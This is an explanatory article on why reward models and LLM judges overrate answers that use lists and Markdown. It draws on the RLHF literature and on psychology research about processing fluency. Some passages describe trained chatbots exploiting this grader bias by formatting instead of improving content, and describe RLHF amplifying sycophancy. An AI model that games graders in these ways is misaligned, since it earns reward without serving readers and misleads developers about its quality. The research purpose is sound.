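# Unjustified reward for lists and structure from AI judges and reward models

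## How a list can earn reward, and when that reward is unjustified

Formatting bias is the tendency of automated graders to overrate AI answers that have lists, headings or bold text. The graders score such an answer higher than a plain one that says the same thing, by more than the structure is worth to the reader. This matters because developers use these graders to train and rank chatbots. Chatbots usually format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text markup in which a number or dash at the start of a line makes a list item and double asterisks around a word make it bold.

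Suppose someone asks a chatbot why leaves turn yellow in autumn. One answer might run:

> In autumn the days get shorter, so the tree stops making chlorophyll, the green pigment in its leaves. The green fades, and yellow pigments that were there all along begin to show.

Here is the same answer as a numbered list:

> 1. The days get shorter in autumn.
> 2. The tree stops making chlorophyll, the green pigment in its leaves.
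> 3. The green fades.
> 4. Yellow pigments that were there all along begin to show.

Two answers like these, one formatted and one in plain prose but meant to say the same thing, are a same-content pair. The list might deserve a higher score if people who ask such questions prefer lists, or if the numbers help them remember the steps. But the list may be no better in any way, and its higher score may be an accident of how the grader was built.

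### From labels to scores

Most graders start from preference labels, which are records that a person or a model chose one of two answers to the same question. Developers collect these comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, judging is much easier than writing, and someone who could not produce a good answer can often still pick the better of two. Some labels use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while the eight-point scale behind early versions of the chatbot Claude had no tie, so labellers had to favour one answer. In practice almost everyone then reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected". The reason for the choice isn't recorded, so if a labeller picks the list about leaves, the record looks the same whether the list was clearer, looked more professional or happened to be on the left.

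A reward model is a model that developers train on these labels to give every answer a single score, r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. Training adjusts the model to shrink a penalty on each labeled pair, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is about 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.31 when the chosen answer is a point ahead and 1.31 when it is a point behind. Any feature that helps predict the labels, including layout, helps shrink the penalty.

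If the model has learned to add 1.0 to the score of any answer that contains a list, and the two answers about leaves are otherwise equal, it predicts that a labeller will prefer the list with probability σ(1.0) = 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Conversely, if labellers choose the list in 73% of otherwise equal pairs, the best-fitting bonus is about 1.0.

The scores then train a policy, the model that will write the answers. In one experiment in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the policy wrote five answers to each question, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the policy towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. Other methods use the score of each new answer directly as the reward. Either way, a bonus can have a larger effect than the 73% figure suggests. That figure is the modelled chance that a labeller would pick the list, but a procedure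 that keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the list every time if the answers are otherwise equal. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or to say which of two is better, without the fitting that a reward model needs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested both types of grader. Its judges were given a question and two answers and asked for "Response 1", "Response 2" or "Tie", followed by a brief justification. These verdicts contain no scores, so researchers cannot measure how many points a list adds and instead count how often the list wins. A reward model trained on a judge's labels, such as the GPT-4 labels in the public training set UltraFeedback, can learn the judge's preferences along with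 its sound judgments.

### Three meanings of "unjustified"

Researchers call a reward for formatting a bias on at least three different grounds, and they do not always keep them apart.

One standard is preference, under which the reward is unjustified if the intended readers do not prefer the list. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied this standard by collecting three human judgements on each of 100 pairs, taking the majority vote, and counting how often a grader disagreed with it. They also compared how often graders and people picked the structured response overall. Both measures are necessary, because a grader and a group of people could each choose the list in 70 of 100 pairs and still disagree on as many as 60 of them. This standard requires a grader to favor lists where readers do, rather than to be indifferent to them.

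Other tests are stricter. Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased grader to pick the formatted response in a same-content pair about 50% of the time, and Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, treats "tie" as the correct verdict. Both standards in effect assume that layout is worth nothing to the reader, which is part of what needs proving. Soumik tried to check this assumption by having two annotators compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, well below the rate for four of the five judges. Soumik takes this as confirmation that the judges' preference is bias and not a real readability advantage. But two annotators provide only weak evidence, and the check measured which version they preferred, not how well they understood it.

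Under a usefulness standard, the reward is unjustified if the list does not help readers find, understand or remember anything. Readers can like a layout without benefiting from it. In psychology, processing fluency is how easy a piece of information feels to take in, and perceived credibility is how believable readers rate a text or its author, whether or not the text is true. Whether fluency raises credibility is a question for experiments. A layout could raise either one without leaving the reader better informed.

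An experiment with Dutch schoolchildren shows that a layout can seem easier to read without measurably improving comprehension, though it tested line breaks rather than bulleted lists. In *Short sentences, easy to read?*, Evers-Vermeul gave 213 seven- and eight-year-olds short texts about gorillas and spiders. Some versions started every sentence on a new line, and others ran the sentences together as a normal paragraph. The children rated the paragraph version as easier to read, though they found neither version nicer, and layout made no detectable difference to their answers on eight comprehension questions. If a grader gave the paragraph version a bonus, the ratings of ease would partly justify it on a preference standard, but the comprehension results would not justify it on a usefulness standard.

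Under the third standard, correctness, the reward is unjustified if it makes a worse answer beat a better one. Suppose the last item of the list about leaves is changed to "The tree makes new yellow pigments", which is false, and the reward model gives the correct paragraph 0.5 more for its content but gives the list its usual 1.0 for layout. The wrong list comes out ahead by 0.5 and wins 62% of the time. This can happen even if readers love lists and remember them better, so that the bonus is fully deserved on the other two standards. Conversely, a bonus of 0.1 that no reader wants or benefits from is unjustified on both of those standards, but it is too small to overturn a lead of 0.5.

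A real difference in content can change a reward model's score very little. In an example about Schrödinger's cat from *RM-Bench*, a test set for reward models (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. This example changed length, not layout, but a bonus for layout would work in the same way.

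RM-Bench measures how much style sways a grader. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles (short, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown), and every right version is paired with every wrong one. A grader that judged only content would be equally accurate whichever answer had the richer style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a standard public set of labels. It chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, below chance, when the wrong answer had the richer style. Formatting doesn't explain the whole gap, because "richer" covers length as well as Markdown, and two of the three pairings in the last group set a short correct answer against a detailed wrong one.

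### Why same-content pairs, and how they go wrong

Researchers want same-content pairs because length and layout are otherwise hard to separate. Comparing the average score of answers with lists to the average of those without is easier, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains that this counts whatever else tends to accompany the feature as part of its effect. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so credit for length can look like credit for layout (the length confound). They may also come from stronger chatbots. In a same-content pair, these influences should cancel. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity of interest as the score of the Markdown version minus the score of the plain version. If a score is simply a value for content plus a bonus for layout, that difference is the bonus.

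Rewriting an answer as a list usually changes the content too. In the two answers about leaves, the paragraph uses "so" to show that the tree stops making chlorophyll because the days get shorter. The list gives both facts but drops the connection, and a reader who did not already know it might take them for two separate things that happen in autumn.

Evers-Vermeul describes the same loss in a Dutch geography textbook, whose account of the flood of 1953 goes from the flooding to the deaths to the ruined houses with hardly a connecting word. Readers who don't supply the causes themselves may end up with "a mere list of facts". In her experiment with the younger children, connecting words made a difference but layout did not. In the running layout, adding words like "because" and "but" raised the average score from 6.22 to 6.86 out of 8. A grader would therefore have some reason to mark down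 the list about leaves for its missing "so". If the list still wins despite that flaw, the bonus for layout is probably larger than the measured gap. Where the rewriting adds something useful, the gap overstates the bonus instead.

Sun and colleagues kept the words fixed by having a model write a Markdown answer and then delete only the markup symbols. They checked 50 of their 500 pairs by hand. This method avoids losing connecting words, but the result is a list without its bullets rather than the paragraph a good writer would have produced, so a grader might reasonably find it awkward. Models also don't always follow the instruction. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, the correct answers in their safety questions shrank from an average of 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 172, a drop that removing markup symbols can hardly explain.

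Reber and colleagues propose rewriting twice. A model turns the original paragraph into a list, then turns that list back into a paragraph, and the list is compared with this new paragraph instead of the original. Both have been through the rewriter, so any habit it has of fixing typos or smoothing the grammar affects both. This works only if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewriting and add to the score separately from the layout. The first condition may not hold for lists. If the "so" is lost on the way to the list and stays lost on the way back, the two versions still match, but the model might well guess the connection and restore it, leaving it in the paragraph and not in the list.

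Bharadwaj and colleagues use this method for their pairs. Small changes in wording still occur in their published example, where "improved mood" in the paragraph becomes "Mood elevation" in the list. In the prompt they print for turning structured answers back into plain ones, they tell the model to remove language that is agreeable to the user and do not mention structure. This is most likely a copying error, since the same text appears under flattery, but it leaves some doubt about how they made the plain answers in their pairs.

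## Three explanations for the reward that lists earn

Suppose a reward model scores the numbered list about leaves one point above the paragraph, and the two differ only in layout. Researchers have suggested three explanations for the extra point. First, people tend to trust text that is easy to take in, and the model may have learned this shortcut from their labels. Second, the list may deserve the point because it gives readers something the paragraph doesn't. Third, the point may come mainly from how developers build graders, with only a slight human preference behind it, or none at all.

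### Inheritance of a human shortcut

The inheritance explanation is a chain of four premises:

1. A list is easier to process than a paragraph with the same content.
2. People judge text that is easy to process to be better and more believable, whatever it says.
3. Labellers, who are often in a hurry, let that impression into their labels.
4. Reward models and LLM judges learn it from the labels.

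In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same argument about familiar wording. They propose that chatbots trained on preference labels keep giving the same few answers to requests like "Tell me a joke about coffee" because annotators systematically favour conventional text. They draw on ideas from psychology: people like things more after repeated exposure, think less critically about information that fits what they expect, and judge easily processed content to be truer and of higher quality.

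Premise 2 combines two effects. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) separates the use of ease as a cue to truth from the pleasant feeling that comes with ease, which makes people like a thing more. A labeller might therefore pick the list because it seems more likely to be right or just because it was nicer to read. So if ease had no effect on belief, part of the premise would still hold.

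The inference from wording to layout is less certain. The line breaks in the list about leaves show where each step begins, which should make the list easier to take in. But without the "so", readers have to work out the cause themselves, which makes the list harder to take in.

In support of premise 3, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) argues that annotators look for shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge by surface properties such as fluency than by things that take effort to check, such as factual accuracy. *Cascading Biases* (2022) calls this satisficing, an older term for settling for a satisfactory choice instead of the best one. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds that annotators often decide before they finish reading, and that the words they skip cluster near the ends of answers. A list suits such readers because they can see its shape and the number of points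 before reading a sentence.

A large number of labels would not necessarily average this out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not a pressure that keeps pushing judgements the same way. Suppose rested labellers are indifferent between the two answers about leaves and hurried ones pick the list 70% of the time. If half the labels come from hurried people, the list wins 60% of the comparisons, and collecting ten times as many labels only measures that 60% more precisely. The paper offers a hypothesis about labellers under stress and doesn't discuss layout, but the same arithmetic applies.

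Premise 4 has a simple form in *Verbalized Sampling*, where the reward for an answer is a sum of three parts:

$$\text{reward} = u + \alpha \log p + \text{noise}$$

Here u is the answer's true usefulness, and p is the probability that a base model, which has had no preference training, assigns to the answer. The weight α sets how much that predictability counts, so familiar text earns extra reward if α is positive. For lists, a term that is 1 for a list and 0 for a paragraph would replace the predictability term, and α would be the bonus. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked equally correct. They found that it was positive, because raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. But equally correct answers can still differ in usefulness, so part of that α could reflect a real difference in usefulness.

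Developers may not notice that a reward model has learned such a habit. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not detect swapped preferences, and that training reward models on the resulting unstable labels did not visibly change the standard metrics. The premise applies less directly to LLM judges, since nobody trains them on labels for the task. They would have to learn the shortcut from their general training, either from text by people who use it or from the preference training that most chatbots go through.

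Instead of relying on fluency, readers may take a list as a sign of effort or judge its thoroughness by counting its points. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that labellers may reward length because longer answers tend to be more comprehensive. Such guesses can be reasonable for human writers, since someone who numbers their points has probably spent time on the answer, but a chatbot can add the numbers with almost no extra computation.

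This version of the inheritance explanation doesn't need the first two premises, and an experiment could distinguish it from the fluency version. If researchers split the four steps about leaves into eight shorter ones without adding content, a bonus for thoroughness should grow. If they printed the list in a faint, hard-to-read typeface, a bonus for fluency should shrink, but a bonus for thoroughness should not.

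### Real value to the reader

The argument that lists have real value is partly a reply to a criticism of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on preference labels described above). Around 2023, people often dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer". The RLHF Book lecture notes *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* define this as changing how an answer looks, such as by adding bullet lists, without adding new capability. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert replies that style is a large part of what people value in writing. For example, *Sapiens* retold known stories and became a bestseller.

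Part of the argument is that layout helps people use an answer. A reader who wants to know only when the green fades can go straight to item 3. Lambert's example compares two versions of the open model Tülu 3 explaining what RLHF is. Before preference training, the model wrote four plain paragraphs. Afterwards, it wrote a numbered list of five points with bold labels, followed by lists of applications and challenges. Lambert judges the information to be similar. Someone looking for the challenges will find them faster in the second answer. But Lambert notes that this answer is also longer, so the example can't show how much of any improvement comes from layout.

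Style and information are also hard to separate. Lambert writes that style is "intertwined with what the information is". A reader can see from the numbers beside the steps about leaves that there are four steps and that they come in order. Deleting the numbers removes some of that information, so the two sides of a same-content pair differ slightly in content if only one has numbers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site that collects people's preferences between chatbots, similarly concludes that in votes on open-ended questions, bias towards a style is difficult to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

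The boldest claim is that liking an answer is a benefit in itself. Lambert argues that if preference training only made chatbots more fun, that would still be "delivered value". LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the researchers who run Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, takes a milder position. It says that from the standpoint of human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". It still presents a ranking that adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists, but warns that adjusting for length may remove some of the quality too. This would happen if something else raised both, such as written-out reasoning in the answer to a reasoning question. The same objection could apply to adjusting for lists.

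One objection to the argument from liking is that it would also justify rewarding flattery. People like flattery, but few developers would count agreement with a user's mistake as a benefit. It also matters whose preferences are measured. Zhang and colleagues point out that the target is the preference of real users, while the labels come from a small group of hired people. A layout that pleases someone paid to compare two answers may not please someone who has to act on one of them.

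Lambert defends some reward for formatting, but he also suggests that automated graders may give too much. In the same appendix, he complains that many developers took preference training "way too far", making large gains on leaderboards scored by LLM judges without proportional gains on Chatbot Arena.

### Excess made by machines

The third explanation is that graders reward lists more than the people whose preferences they should reproduce would.

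The simplest explanation is that models write many of the labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-4 typically favors lists and bold text more strongly than people do. If a reward model learns this preference from GPT-4's labels, human habits are at most an indirect source of it.

Lists also tend to appear alongside qualities that deserve reward. Suppose a strong chatbot uses lists in 80% of its answers and a weak one in 20%, and labellers prefer the strong chatbot's answer 75% of the time purely for its content. In 64% of comparisons only the strong chatbot uses a list, and in 4% only the weak one does. When just one answer has a list, that answer wins (0.64 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.25) / 0.68, or 72% of the time, even though the labellers ignored layout. A reward model that judged content perfectly would gain nothing from this pattern, but one that judges content imperfectly and detects lists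 easily can lower its training loss by adding a bonus for lists. The length confound can create the same pattern.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose a broader version, in which reward models learn to respond to the writing habits of the chatbots whose answers appear in their training data. They measured how predictable each answer was to one chatbot compared with a panel of others, and checked whether this correlated with the answer's reward. All five reward models showed correlations, which averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular chatbots. By the researchers' rough estimate, this accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for those chatbots. These effects are modest and cover a chatbot's whole style, of which lists are only a part.

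LLM judges may have a fluency bias of their own, favoring text they can easily predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites evidence that judges score such text more generously than people do. Lists might be easy to predict for a judge that has seen many formatted answers, which would produce a bonus without any human shortcut. However, the paper's own experiment gives little support to the idea that preference training creates this bias. Training made two families of small models write more predictable stories, but it barely changed how much the same models preferred predictable stories as judges. The upper estimate of the change was about 5 percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

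Finally, training may turn a slight lean towards lists in the data into a consistent preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that structured answers are overrepresented among those annotators choose, and that standard training magnifies such "subtle data artifacts". Some of this magnification occurs even when the reward model fits people's preferences accurately. If labellers pick the list in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the best-fitting bonus for a list is about 0.41, which makes the list score higher in every such pair. A researcher who counts how often the list scores higher will get 100% for the reward model and 60% for people, and may conclude that the model overvalues lists, though it does so only if the bonus is above 0.41.

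The policy can then take the tilt further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for flattery, but their central result covers any trait of an answer. In the ideal case, training reweights the base model's answers by their reward r:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here β is the strength of the training, and 1/β is the weight of a penalty for drifting from the base model. If answers are otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a list by 1.5 for each unit of β. A model that starts with lists in 40% of its answers moves to 50% at β = 1, 84% at β = 5 and 97% at β = 10. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1 in some of their runs, which corresponds to β = 10, although real training only approximates the formula. The starting rate also matters, because training can't amplify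 lists in a model that never writes them.

Shapira and colleagues say that this process can amplify a bias but cannot create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. The growth would be the same if the 0.41 were fully deserved. A chatbot that answers nearly everything in bullet points is therefore poor evidence for any one of the three explanations.

### Which explanations can be true together

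Any two of these explanations can be true at once. For example, labellers may use lists as a shortcut and slightly favour them, and the grader may then learn a stronger preference than theirs. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to both the data and the learning process, because surface cues do predict which answer people chose, and training exploits and perhaps exaggerates those cues. Zhang and colleagues likewise allow that some format biases may be intrinsic to human preference and still cause problems once a policy is trained against them.

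A list can have real value and still earn excess reward. It might be worth 0.2 to its readers and earn a reward of 1.0. Real value is also compatible with a human shortcut, because the same line breaks that help someone find the third step may make the whole answer seem more accurate than it is. These explanations conflict only when someone claims that one of them accounts for the whole reward.

The harder dispute is how to classify a preference that comes from ease alone. If liking is a benefit in itself, a labeller who enjoys the list more has received something of value. The inheritance and real-value explanations then describe the same fact and differ only over its worth. Experiments can't settle that difference, but they can show whether the list also leaves readers better informed, which is the test under the usefulness standard.

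The table gives the predictions of each explanation if it were the whole source of the reward.

| Question | Inherited shortcut | Real value | Machine-made excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ease raise belief? | Yes, if the shortcut is fluency and works through belief | No prediction | No prediction |
| Do lists help readers? | Not enough to explain the reward | Yes, unless liking alone counts as value | Not enough to explain the reward |
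| Do people prefer lists at equal length? | Yes, most of all when hurried | Yes, most of all where a list suits the question | Little or not at all |
| Do judges exceed people? | No, once the measure is fair to both | No, once the measure is fair to both | Yes |
| Does removing the reward cost quality? | No, though people may like the answers less | Yes | No |

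## Whether text that is easy to read is believed more

The inheritance explanation depends on its second premise, that people judge easily processed text to be better and more believable, whatever it says. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since the 1990s. In a typical experiment, they make one of two statements with the same meaning easier to take in, then ask people how true it seems. These statements are much like same-content pairs, except that they are usually one sentence long and differ in print, sound or wording instead of layout.

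### The founding experiments

The psychologists Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, varied only the colour of the print. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. This was a bias, because the colour of a statement is no evidence of whether it is true.

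*Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000) compared unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", with versions that replaced a word to break the rhyme ("What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks"). People rated the rhyming originals as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. It is less clear that they did so because rhymes are easier to read. In *The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999), people rated rhyming versions as more accurate even though they found both versions equally comprehensible. Rhymes may be easier to process in a way that readers don't report, or people may believe them more because they sound nice.

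*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 30 experiments on ease of processing, briefly describes Oppenheimer's 2006 experiments on how people judge authors. Participants read essays in simple or complex language, or in clear or unclear print, and then decided whether to accept the applicant who wrote them or judged how intelligent the author was. Complex language and poor print both led to worse evaluations. Readers have some reason to mark a writer down for needlessly long words, which are a fault in the writing, but an unclear font is much weaker evidence of someone's intelligence.

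Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, found something similar for speech. In the first of two experiments, described in USC Today, 97 participants watched clips of two conference talks, one with good sound and one with poor sound, and rated them from 1 to 5. Poor sound lowered their ratings of the talk, the speaker's intelligence and likeability, and the importance of the research. The second experiment used radio interviews with scientists and had the same result.

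Reber and Schwarz asked whether a claim was true, while Oppenheimer's experiments and Newman and Schwarz's mostly asked about the quality of a person or their work. Someone can think less of a speaker because of a bad microphone without believing that the speaker's claims are false.

### Why ease might seem like truth

According to Reber and Schwarz, people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read because they mistake the ease for familiarity and take familiarity as a sign that the statement is true.

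It is often reasonable to infer that a familiar claim is true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, point out that people mostly pass on what they believe, and that a fact has one true version but many false ones. If someone in the USA did invent the ice cream cone in 1924, people should come across that date more often than 1936 or 1955. Readers go wrong earlier, when they think a claim is easy to read because they have seen it before, but the ease actually comes from the print. This mistake is easy to make because many things can create a feeling of ease. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list several, including contrast, handwriting, fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

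The conclusions people draw from how easy a text is to read also depend on what they are judging. In one experiment in the *Designing persuasive health materials* review, people who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it. They seem to have mistaken the difficulty of reading the instructions for a sign that the exercise itself was hard.

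Another possibility is that people learn from experience that statements that are easy to read tend to be true. If so, different experience should teach them the opposite. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Unkelbach (2007) had people judge obvious statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them whether they were right. All the true statements were in faint colours and all the false ones in strong colours. When they then judged statements they couldn't check, they thought the faint ones were more likely to be true.

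Silva and colleagues repeated this training with 45 students, teaching some that strong colours meant "false" and others that repeated statements were false. The second lesson was harder to teach. In another experiment, people who had learned to distrust strong colours still trusted repeated statements. So people can tell these two sources of ease apart, and a short lesson can reverse the link between clear print and truth. If lists gain credibility through a similar link, feedback might weaken it in labellers too, at least on questions with a right answer.

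If people believe easy text more because they mistake the ease for something else, the effect should also shrink once they notice where the ease comes from. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found some support for this. Rhyme gave sayings less of an advantage when they cautioned people to distinguish a saying's wording from its meaning.

However, warnings did not help in larger experiments on a different kind of wording. Skylark (2021), in *More is easier*, studied pairs such as "Farming causes more environmental damage than manufacturing does" and "Manufacturing causes less environmental damage than farming does". Both make the same comparison, but people are more likely to agree with the "more" version. An earlier experiment by other researchers had suggested that a warning about awkward wording reduced the effect, but it had only about 40 people per group and a p-value of 0.037, just under the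 usual threshold of 0.05. Skylark ran nine experiments with 5,643 participants. In two of them, with over 1,000 people in total, warning participants not to judge by how easily the sentences read had no meaningful effect.

Skylark's other results give some support to the idea that ease of reading was involved. The effect appeared for several sets of statements about the environment, but not for all materials. Where it appeared, people also read the "more" versions faster, and the difference in reading time explained part of the difference in agreement. In a set where the wording didn't affect judged truth, it didn't meaningfully affect reading time either. Skylark still thinks other mechanisms probably also contribute.

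Perhaps people can follow a warning about rhyme because a rhyme is easy to hear, whereas few readers notice that "more" is easier to read than "less". A list is as easy to notice as a rhyme, but labellers who notice one may still not know how much it has influenced them, and they may think the list deserves credit.

### How large the effect is

Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Silva and colleagues give a d of 0.13 for Reber and Schwarz's experiment. Parks and Toth's study of fonts had a d of 0.12, and the effect of font was significant only in combination with another factor. Other experiments on contrast had much larger effects, including 0.51 in one and 1.09 to 1.65 in another.

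More recent work suggests that the small figures are closer to the truth, and perhaps still too high. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that varied the contrast of statements. Higher contrast made the statements easier to read, as shown by faster reading times, but did not affect how true people judged them to be. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast "may not be as robust as previously thought".

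Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found that contrast affected how true statements seemed, but had a far larger effect on how pretty they looked. Participants saw trivia statements in high or low contrast. Half of the statements paraphrased ones they had read earlier, and half were new. In the first experiment, 132 people rated how true the statements were and another 132 rated how pretty they looked, both on six-point scales. In the second, 102 people made both kinds of judgement, and learned which one to make only after the statement had disappeared. The table shows how many points high contrast and earlier exposure each added.

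| Change | Judged truth | Judged beauty |
|---|---|---|
| High instead of low contrast, experiment 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| High instead of low contrast, experiment 2 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| Repeated instead of new content, experiment 1 | 0.43 | no detectable effect |
| Repeated instead of new content, experiment 2 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

These results show that making text easier to read can make it much more attractive but hardly more believable. The large effect on beauty isn't surprising, since people who rate the look of a sentence in faint print are partly rating the print. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people rely on whichever kind of ease seems relevant to the question. They also suspect that contrast matters more in experiments where people have no better basis for judging.

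The evidence on repetition is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. The effect was 0.37, on a scale almost identical to d, after correcting for the fact that small studies tend to report large effects. The correction was necessary because an earlier review had found significant results in 96% of studies, a suspiciously high share. According to research Ye and colleagues cite, the effect persists when people have relevant knowledge or are paid to be accurate.

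The 0.37 doesn't apply directly to lists, because lists don't repeat anything. Repetition may also raise belief for reasons other than ease. Ye and colleagues discuss one theory that a repeated statement seems true because it fits with more of what people have in memory. The 0.13 is a better guide for a change that only makes text easier to see, but Aktepe and Heck's studies suggest that the real effect could be close to zero.

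### When ease makes no difference, or lowers credibility

Most of these experiments used trivia that participants knew little about. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) instead used texts of about 240 words on climate change, and all 43 students who took part already firmly believed that humans are its main cause. Each student read four texts, two that attributed climate change to human activity and two that attributed it to natural causes, such as changes in the sun. In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and abbreviations and the other used everyday words.

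On a seven-point scale, the students rated the easy texts' authors as more credible than the hard texts' authors, by 4.33 to 3.49. Nearly all of this difference came from texts that agreed with the students' beliefs, where the scores were 5.40 for easy and 3.95 for hard. When the texts disagreed with their beliefs, the scores were 3.26 and 3.02, too close to show a real difference in so small a study. The premise requires easy text to be more credible "whatever it says", which the study didn't find. The texts that disagreed with the students were also scientifically wrong, so it is unclear whether the students resisted them because of their beliefs or because they knew the texts were wrong. Everyday words may also have helped the students understand the argument, which would be a legitimate reason for higher ratings.

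If lists work the same way, they would help an answer the labeller already finds plausible but do little for one the labeller thinks is wrong. A labeller who knew why leaves turn yellow would be unlikely to choose the list with the false last step just because it was easy to read. Lists would be more likely to mislead labellers when they hadn't noticed the error. Scharrer and colleagues found that students who read an easy text they agreed with trusted their own judgement more than after a hard one (4.56 against 3.51) and were less keen to consult an expert (3.88 against 4.86). Labellers who react this way to an easy list may check it less.

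The students also seemed to notice difficulty more than ease. In explaining their judgements, 35% to 37% mentioned comprehensibility when the text was hard, but only 7% to 14% did when it was easy. The effect may therefore be partly a penalty for text that is hard to follow. A plainly worded paragraph would incur little penalty, so rewriting it as a list would help less.

People sometimes find a picture more credible when it is harder to process. In *Visualizing pathogens*, Skulmowski and Rey (2020) showed 41 people a picture of a smooth, round bacterium and a picture of one with threads and hairs, which is harder to process. People were more convinced that the second picture was accurate. Another experiment, with 50 people and six bacteria, had a similar result, and drawing the bacteria realistically also made the pictures more credible. The irregular details probably looked like signs of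 accuracy. But neither the shapes nor the realism made people more likely to believe the accompanying information.

Information about the source can also override the effect of ease on belief. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants saw statements attributed to experts, laypeople or unknown sources, and some of the statements had pictures that added no evidence. Such pictures presumably make statements easier to process, but they had no effect on judged truth, and participants relied only on the source.

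### A separate claim about hard-to-read fonts

People sometimes confuse this research with the claim that hard-to-read print makes readers think more carefully. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, found that a hard-to-read font had no effect on how many maths problems people solved. Their analysis combined the best-known experiment, in which people solved more problems with tempting wrong answers when the font was hard to read, with 16 attempts to repeat it.

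*Hard to read font reduces the causality bias* reports a positive result on another task. Participants looked for a causal link where there was none, and those who did the task in a hard-to-read font overestimated the link less. This result alone does not show that difficult print improves reasoning in general. The failed replications are not evidence against an effect of reading ease on judged truth, because a reader could find faint text less believable without reasoning any better about it.

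### What this implies for a labeller

A labeller usually sees two answers side by side, which may make ease of reading matter more. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond to ease mainly when it differs from what came before or from what they expected. In one experiment they describe, high-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had just changed. In another, repeated statements seemed truer only when they were mixed with new ones. A list next to a paragraph provides this kind of difference.

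But the evidence for this is mixed. Aktepe and Heck tried to replicate the contrast experiment and found that sudden changes in contrast had no effect on judged truth. Bias can also occur without a direct comparison. Michigan Public (2025) describes experiments in which Scholl, Walter and Ongchoco played hundreds of listeners recordings of people making insurance claims or interviewing for jobs, some with tinny sound. Each listener heard only one recording, yet Scientific American reports that poor sound consistently lowered their judgements of the speaker. Wänke and Hansen could reply that the listeners were comparing the recording with how voices normally sound.

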